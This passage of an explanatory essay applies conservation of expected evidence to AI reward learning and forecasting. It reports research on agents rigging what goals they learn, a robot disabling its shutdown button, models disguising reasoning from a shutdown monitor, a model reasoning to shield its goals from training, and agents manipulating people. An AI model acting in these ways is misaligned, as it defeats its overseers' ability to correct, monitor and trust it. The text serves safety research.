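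P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over all environments μ

Under this definition, the environment determines the probability of each reward function, and the history matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in.

The other definition concerns averages. Let e(h) be the average of the reward functions after history h, weighted by their probabilities. A process is unriggable if, from every point in the history onwards, the expected value of e(h) is the same whatever policy the agent follows, a policy being a rule for choosing actions. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse fails, as the paper's main example shows. A child wants to know whether to become a banker or a doctor, asks one parent, and takes the answer as final. Everything depends on what the child believes about the parents beforehand:

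| The child's prior | Expected result of asking the mother | Expected result of asking the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Uninfluenceable |
| The answers are independent, and each is equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
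| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

If the parents agree, there is a fact about the right career and either of them can reveal it. If their answers are independent, there is no such fact. In one possible environment, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". Hearing "banker" from the mother makes the child certain of banking without ruling out this environment, so banking would have to be right in it. By the same reasoning, a child who hears "doctor" from the father becomes certain of medicine, so medicine would have to be right in it too.

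The martingale from the first section reappears here, with reward functions in place of credences. Under any one policy, the agent's expected final reward function is automatically a martingale. In an unriggable process, this expectation does not depend on the policy, so it is a martingale whatever the agent does next. Armstrong and colleagues' definition therefore applies the requirement in Armstrong's first rule to goals, and it has the same gap.

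An agent can influence what it learns even when the learning process is unriggable, as a game of chess shows. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white and gets its reward if white wins, or plays black and gets its reward if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards without swapping the sides, so that it is rewarded for losing. Each reward function has a 50% chance whether or not the agent makes the swap, so the process is unriggable. The agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

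Their Theorem 4 is a partial converse. On a large enough set of environments, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same predictions about observations and the same average reward function after every history. An agent's best policy depends only on those averages, so it behaves the same way under both. With independent parents, the counterpart uses some odd reward functions. When both parents would say "banker", the right reward function is one and a half times the banker's score minus half the doctor's. When they would disagree, it is half of each. A child who hears "banker" from the mother averages these two and gets exactly the banker's reward function. The equivalence holds but gives little comfort, since the agent that throws its chess games would also throw them under the uninfluenceable counterpart.

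### A certain loss

Unriggable processes do rule out one kind of folly. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". A banker's career scores 10 by the banker's reward function and a doctor's scores 1 by the doctor's, because banking is easier to succeed at. Asking the mother costs 1 point under both reward functions:

| | Score by the banker's reward function | Score by the doctor's reward function |
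|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by either standard. But a child who asks the mother will adopt the banker's standard and score 9, while one who asks the father will adopt the doctor's and score 1, so the child asks the mother. A bookmaker can inflict a similar loss on an agent whose updates break its own rules, but the child loses out without anyone else exploiting the flaw.

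Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises its expected score under an unriggable learning process never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse by every reward function it might learn. They also prove, in Theorem 7, that a process is riggable exactly when the agent would choose such a policy under some relabelling of the reward functions, meaning a replacement of each function with another that preserves weighted averages. The theorem does not show that every riggable process leads to such a choice with its original reward functions.

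### What would have been in the envelope

The paper also gives a way to make any process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximise the reward function that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago can only find out what is there, but an agent told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write the contents itself. Designers can fix this by telling the agent to maximise what somebody would have written in the next hour if nobody had switched it on. The agent could still tamper with the envelope, but it would learn nothing from doing so about what would have been there. Formally, the designers pick a default policy and work out, for each environment, which reward function the original process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy.

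Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid. The agent starts with money one square to its north, a stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. Taking the money scores 10 for a banker, taking the stethoscope scores 1 for a doctor, and each turn subtracts 0.1. The first parent the agent reaches determines its career, and until then it assigns each reward function a probability of 50%. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk to the mother, so its correct career is whichever one she would name. They trained both agents 1,000 times in each setting using Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent learns by trial and error how much each action is worth.

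| What the parents would say | Standard agent's own estimate | Standard agent's score by the correct reward function | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, either equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first setting, the standard agent walks to the mother for an answer it can already predict, because it adopts the banker's goal only after hearing that answer. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent repeats the cake-or-death error. It asks neither parent, continues to give the banker's goal half the weight, and takes the money for a nominal reward of 4.9, although the money is worth nothing under the correct goal, the doctor's.

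The result for independent answers is weaker evidence. The standard agent asks the father because he is nearer, and the experimenters count this as a mistake half the time because they made the mother the authority. If they had chosen visiting the father as the default policy, the same behaviour would have counted as correct and scored 5.2. Designers must still choose the authority that the counterfactual method protects.

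### Goals that people can still correct

Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process which people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". Designers who want to rule out rigging must therefore decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". This is awkward because the usual reason for having an agent learn its goals is that nobody can specify them fully beforehand. They leave open whether some "almost unriggable" process would be easier to correct.

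Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, identify further problems. An uninfluenceable learner may still have a strong enough incentive to get information that it interrogates people by force. A counterfactual learner may ignore a genuine correction because nobody would have made it under the default policy. The main alternative is to treat the intended reward function as a hidden fact and learn about it directly from what people say and do. Such a learner depends heavily on its prior and on its assumptions about how people's behaviour reflects what they want. It cannot check those assumptions against the data, since it never observes the intended reward function. If they are wrong, it may treat a valid correction as uninformative.

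Current language models raise a related worry about correction. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that the model sometimes reasons, unprompted, that its actions in what it takes to be training could reinforce the same behaviour later. The agent in the 2020 model weighs several reward functions and steers towards an easy one. GLM-5.3 instead seemed to be protecting goals it already had from being changed by an outside training procedure.

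A more recent proposal, *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025), aims for goals that give an agent no reason to block changes people send through an approved channel. Suppose a robot can walk directly to its target, where it may receive a shutdown request, or take a detour to disable the request button. The direct route is worth 10 if the robot refuses any request and 5 if it accepts, and the detour is worth 9 either way. Hudson first lets the robot refuse requests at no cost, so it no longer needs the detour. The new goal scores each route as if the robot had refused, and adds a small bonus for accepting. The direct route with acceptance now scores slightly more than 10, the highest of the four options. The robot receives this score when it chooses the action and does not plan for later scores, so it gains nothing by preserving its goal.

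Hudson proved that, under stated conditions, this works for nearly any goal without loss of performance, and found the intended behaviour in simple grid experiments. In tests on language models, instructions based on the idea sharply reduced how often the models disguised their reasoning from a monitor that could shut them down. The method needs good predictions of what would happen if the agent refused. It also does not discourage ways of blocking an update that have no downside for the agent, so designers must make sure that each has one.

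### Manipulation by other routes

An unriggable process can still reward an agent for manipulating people. Suppose the designers give the agent a fixed reward function that counts how often its teacher smiles. The probability of this reward function is 100% after every history, so the process is both unriggable and uninfluenceable, but the agent has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. The definitions cover the agent's influence over which reward function it learns, and do not restrict what it does to people to score well on that function. Armstrong and colleagues never claimed otherwise, but readers could easily take "uninfluenceable" to mean a broader kind of safety.

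A deeper difficulty arises if there is no fixed set of human preferences to learn. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model people whose preferences change, partly because of what an AI does to them. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he rates this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates further exposure at +100. An AI that adds up his ratings as he gives them will convert him if it has more than two steps to work with. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI might pursue instead of simply assuming stable preferences, and find a flaw in each:

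| Whose judgement counts | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores earlier objections to the AI's influence |
| The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences and make the later person miserable |
| The person as they would have been without the AI | Gives up on improving on that course, and can still reward influence |
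| The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Often permits only inaction |
| The person now, with no planning ahead | Limits what the AI can do, and still rewards tricks that pay off at once, such as clickbait |
| One version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to make the choice |
| Every version the person could become, each of which must find the AI no worse than inaction | Often permits only inaction |

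The fourth row is the closest to the counterfactual repair. The example of Derek, who longs to be a poet but would never become one unprompted, shows its weakness. If an AI follows the preferences he would have had without it, it pushes him into writing poetry, and he then hates the life. The AI did not tamper with its standard, but it changed Derek into someone who rejects the result. These examples are small and artificial, and they show only that each objective can fail, not how often. But Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows exactly how people's preferences will change, so better learning would not remove the problem. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) builds on their model and likewise holds that alignment has no definite target until somebody decides which of a person's changing preferences should count.

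## When is it a mistake to expect to become more worried about AI?

Conservation of expected evidence also limits what AI forecasters can consistently expect to believe later. In 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4, Joe Carlsmith observed that many people became much more worried about "AI doom", his term for an existential catastrophe caused by AI systems with the wrong goals, with each impressive new model. He thought this was reasonable for people who were surprised by the progress. But someone who already expects AI to become far more capable should not need to see that happen before worrying.

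His example concerns GPT-6, which was then years away. Someone gives an 80% chance to its being "scary smart", and would put the chance of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not. Their estimate today must then be:

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

The estimate of doom will probably rise by 8 points, from 42% to 50%, but it has a one in five chance of falling by 32, to 10%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes cancel. Carlsmith worries about people who start at 18% instead. Before GPT-6 exists, they expect to put doom at only 20% if it is scary smart, but when they see that it is, they jump to 50%. They didn't predict how they would react to a model they had already imagined, which leaves them open to a Dutch book.

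OpenAI has since released GPT-6. Anyone who accepted the example's probabilities and found the model scary smart should now be at 50%, only 8 points higher than before. A jump from 10% to 50% needs another explanation, such as evidence about something besides the model's abilities, or an earlier estimate that was too low. A release can also count against the fastest forecasts. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that by August 2025 models might succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) found progress somewhat faster than its historical rate, but no very large jumps.

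Carlsmith had made the mistake himself. In 2021 he put the chance of doom by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of advanced, goal-directed AI would be built by then at 65%. Dividing 5 by 65 gives a 7.7% chance of doom if such systems exist. His estimates therefore implied that, if he saw machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be about 92% sure that doom would not follow. On reflection he expected to be more worried than that, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

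### Trusting a future gut reaction

This correction makes sense only if the later fear is worth trusting. Carlsmith generally trusts it, because his later self will have seen more, and because people can learn things from seeing something up close that they wouldn't learn from a description. He writes that a journalist may have the right casualty count, but that he, Carlsmith, would trust a soldier to know what a casualty means. He had also noticed times when his gut feelings failed to reflect things he knew. In April 2023, a paper about 25 AI characters living in a simulated town made him feel that we are more likely to be living in a simulation, although a year earlier he would have confidently predicted that somebody would build such a thing.

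In other cases, it is a mistake to defer to the reaction one expects to have. People with a phobia of flying know that they will overestimate the chance of a crash once they are on the plane, so they should not raise their estimate in advance. Gut reactions can also be too weak, since people quickly get used to new machines and then stop counting them as the AI they had feared. Carlsmith calls whether to defer a judgement call, but he insists that anyone who would defer to their later alarm must also defer to their later calm. The theorem does not determine how far to defer, because that depends on how much error one expects in the later reaction.

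### The waterfall

An agent usually expects its credence to move towards the truth, so people who think doom unlikely should usually expect to grow less worried. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with an exception. Suppose you are in a boat and are 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is none, a sign one mile down will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so you put your chance of dying at 8%. There is an 80% chance that you will pass the first mile without seeing a sign, and your estimate will then rise to 10%. If you do see the sign, it will drop to zero. You should therefore expect to become more afraid of dying, even though you think it unlikely that you will die.

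Someone might similarly think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, will probably arrive by 2070 and will probably be safe. If they also think evidence about its arrival will come before evidence about its safety, they should expect to worry more for a while. This reasoning fails if they could learn about safety early, just as it would fail if you could hear the size of the waterfall from upstream.

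The expected rise is also small. A missing sign rules out only the worlds without a waterfall, so it multiplies the passenger's estimate of the risk by 1/0.8, or 1.25. A passenger who jumps to 50% must have either learned something about the size of the waterfall or been wrong before. By the same calculation, becoming certain that the relevant systems were coming would have raised Carlsmith's estimate from 5% to 7.7%, which is not enough to explain why it more than doubled.

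### Very low and very high estimates

The rule that a credence has at most a 1/k chance of growing k-fold restricts extreme estimates the most. Carlsmith uses an estimate from the philosopher David Thorstad, who put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Someone with that estimate can give at most a one in 10,000 chance to ever reaching 0.2%, and at most one in 50,000 to ever reaching 1%. If they also thought it more likely than not that GPT-6 would be as capable as it is, seeing those capabilities can at most double their estimate, to 0.00004%. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of doom can give at most a 1% chance to ever dropping to 99%.

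Conservation of expected evidence also applies to people who are waiting for a respectable authority to make the case for doom. Suppose a critic would raise their probability of doom to 1% if a leading journal published that case, and thinks there is a 10% chance that one will. The critic's probability should already be at least 0.1%.

Carlsmith warns against using this arithmetic to score points. If you press people for the probability that the next president will be a potato, they may say one in 10⁵⁰ and a moment later one in 10⁴⁰. By the rule, people who gave the first answer should have expected at most a one in ten billion chance of later giving the second. But nobody who answers such a question has worked out a probability, let alone a forecast of their own later answers. Thorstad came to think his own figure was too generous, and he also doubted that anyone can estimate AI risk by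 a sound method. A very large revision shows that at least one of the two estimates was badly made, but not which. Carlsmith advises people whose old number was too low to say "oops" and change it rather than stay near it for the sake of consistency.

### Evidence for concern and evidence for comfort

In 2018 Carlsmith overheard someone worried about AI say he would accept empirical arguments for concern, "but only a priori arguments for comfort". Spee's judges reasoned in much the same way. If signs of deception in AI systems would make that person more worried, the absence of those signs has to make him less worried.

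The best reply is that some dangers give little warning. Carlsmith grants this and calls them "King Lear problems", after the king who learned what his daughters were like only once he had given them his kingdom. With such dangers, a year without warning signs should lower worry only slightly, but it should still lower it. Suppose someone puts the danger at 30%, and thinks an alarming sign has a 10% chance of appearing by next year if the danger is real and a 1% chance if it is not. The sign would raise their estimate to 81%, and a year without it would lower the estimate to 28%. If the sign did appear, they couldn't say that their view had led them to expect it, since they gave it a probability of only 3.7%.

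### Means, medians and dates

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and not every number in it has to be a martingale. The probability that AGI arrives by the end of 2030 is a martingale because it is a credence in a fixed claim. The mean arrival date is also a martingale, as long as it is finite, because it is an average over possible dates. The median, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, need not be a martingale, and it is the number forecasters publish most often.

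Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to 2027 and 40% to 2040, and is about to learn which is right:

| | Before | If 2027 is right (60%) | If 2040 is right (40%) | Expected later value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2032.2 | 2027 | 2040 | 2032.2 |
| Median | 2027 | 2027 | 2040 | 2032.2 |

The forecaster can expect the median to move later by 5.2 years on average, yet has no reason to change it now. If the two probabilities were swapped, the median would start at 2040 and the forecaster would expect it to move earlier by the same amount. The most likely year can also differ from the median. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, moved his median to 2028 while the team was writing it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the scenario kept its date partly because he still thought 2027 was the most likely year.

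The expected arrival date of AGI can also move later just because time passes without it. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each year, the mean wait is ten years. After a year without AGI, the mean wait is still ten years, so the expected date is a year later. The 10% chance that AGI arrives in the first year, nine years ahead of the original mean, balances the 90% chance of this one-year delay.

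Many surveys avoid an infinite mean by asking for a date on the assumption that AGI arrives this century. This brings back a predictable drift, even in the mean. For example, a forecaster might give 40% to 2030, 40% to 2050 and 20% to never. Assuming AGI arrives, the mean date is 2040. If the forecaster will soon learn only whether 2030 is right, this conditional mean has a 40% chance of becoming 2030 and a 60% chance of becoming 2050. Its expected value is therefore 2042, two years later than the current mean.

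### Revisions in both directions

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, have moved their timelines both later and earlier. *a visualization of changing agi timelines* shows that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic moved their dates later during 2025, and that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier in 2026. The evidence was mixed. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put measured progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to about 75%. By the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median for AI that a leading company would value more than all its human software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported slightly shorter timelines again.

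The November revision was far larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast of the group, had given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Their main new evidence was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the same METR report that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

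Lifland and his co-authors took METR's report to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November, so they had not simply ignored something they expected. A surprise this big justifies a big revision, and it is also evidence that the model was poor. They list possible reasons for its failure without settling on any.

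Larger panels have moved less. In spring 2026, the median expert surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expected AGI by 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) by 2047, assuming it arrives this century. The survey measured revisions on a different question, how large AI's impact will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. 15% of participants raised their forecasts by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one.

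Three revisions towards earlier dates in one year are weak evidence of slow updating. If earlier and later were equally likely each time, all three revisions would go in the same direction one time in four. Many forecasters moving together adds little evidence, because they read the same news. *a visualization of changing agi timelines* also argues that if the chart suggests how people will update soon, one should update now. That follows only if one expects revisions to go that way on average. If forecasters use their evidence well, the direction of their past revisions does not predict the average of their future ones.

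A coherent forecaster can revise in the same direction many times. For example, the probability that an event will happen by a deadline may fall slightly every day as the deadline approaches. A run of revisions to a mean date is even weaker evidence of a mistake, because the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin prove that, for any sequence of mean forecasts, some coherent forecaster would probably produce it. The forecaster need only have given a small probability to a huge move in the other direction. To judge a run of mean dates, one must also know how widely the forecaster's probabilities were spread.

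### Movement and uncertainty

Repeated swings are harder to justify. If someone updates rationally, a credence of 20% has at most a two in three chance of reaching 30%, and a credence of 30% has at most a seven in eight chance of returning to 20%. The probability of ten such round trips is therefore less than 0.5%. Carlsmith admits that he and many other people swing between alarm and calm about AI. Grace suggested to him that people can hold only part of their evidence in mind at once, so the numbers they state vary with what comes to mind.

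Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turn the same idea into a test that needs no knowledge of what the forecaster saw. They measure movement by adding up the squares of all the changes in a credence, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at certainty. For any coherent agent, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If a credence moves from p to q, algebra gives:

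(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The agent already knows 2p − 1, and the average of q is p, so the right side averages zero.

Their example is the credence that two fair coins will both land heads. It starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first coin lands heads, the credence rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16. If the first coin lands tails, the credence drops to 0%, for a movement of 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty, all of which is resolved. In Carlsmith's GPT-6 example, the expected movement and the expected reduction in uncertainty are both 0.0256.

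In the 2019 draft of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who had forecast 291 geopolitical events. The volunteers' credences moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. People with excess movement in the first half of a year tended to have it in the second half too, which suggests a stable habit. Random noise in the reported numbers could explain the result only if it were implausibly large. Prices in a sports betting market had only about 5% excess movement. In *How Much Can I Make?*, Brown and Chan (2025) found that Americans' expectations about wages moved 5.18 times as much as their uncertainty fell.

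The test is good at detecting when people overreact or forget what they knew, because both errors repeatedly move a credence back towards 50%. It cannot reject a single series of tiny steps, such as a forecast with a deadline can produce. It also misses any mistake made from a credence of exactly 50%, where 2p − 1 is zero.

### Do language models argue themselves into their first opinion?

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, look for a different pattern, a tendency to move further in whichever direction one already leans. They had six language models reason step by step about forecasting questions, disputed opinions from an online debating forum, and whether a conference would accept a paper. A separate model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and scored the belief it expressed from 0 to 1. They then fitted a straight line:

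change in belief = β₁ × starting belief + β₀ + error

The Martingale Score is the slope, β₁, which should be zero if the starting belief does not predict the change. A positive score means that models that initially favour a claim move further towards it than models that initially doubt it.

The score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for disputed opinions. At 0.037, a model that starts at 80% moves about 2 percentage points further upwards in each step of reasoning than one that starts at 20%. Telling the models to think critically barely lowered the average score across all the experiments, from 0.075 with no instruction to 0.072.

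On forecasting questions, setups with Martingale Scores further from zero made less accurate predictions. He and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. Setups with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than 0.25, and those near 0.04 did worse. He and colleagues found no such link for paper acceptances. The comparison is between setups, so it doesn't prove that entrenchment caused the errors, and the models are all from 2025 or earlier.

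### Errors that an outsider can see

Both tests average the actual changes in a forecaster's credences, whereas the theorem concerns the average change expected under the forecaster's own probabilities. A coherent forecaster with badly calibrated credences can therefore fail them. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to many claims, of which 80% prove true, and 40% to many others, of which 20% prove true. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, the expected change is always zero. But as the forecaster learns which claims are true, credences in the first group will rise by 20 points on average and those in the second will fall by 20, giving a Martingale Score of 2. The score is high because the initial credences were too close to 50%, not because the forecaster clung to any opinion.

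Overconfidence produces excess movement instead. If a forecaster gives 90% to claims of which 80% prove true, the average movement once the truth is known is 0.17, against an initial uncertainty of 0.09. Some of the 20% excess among the geopolitical forecasters could therefore have come from overconfident first estimates rather than from overreaction to news. Some of the language models' positive scores could have come from underconfident first answers. The models' worse accuracy suggests this is not the full explanation, since moving away from an underconfident answer should improve a forecast.

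Economists have long known that professional forecasts of interest rates are biased and that earlier revisions predict the errors. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2024), in *Learning about the Long Run*, show that Bayesian forecasters would make the same errors if they did not know the process behind the data and had to learn features of it that are hard to infer. Someone still learning how fast AI improves might likewise revise in one direction for years while using each new piece of evidence properly.

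Such forecasters cannot find the problem by examining their own expectations. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) explains that, under standard conditions, a Bayesian agent is certain that its credences will converge on the truth. It is certain of this even if the possibilities it considers don't include the truth, because it then gives zero probability to the data that would lead it astray.
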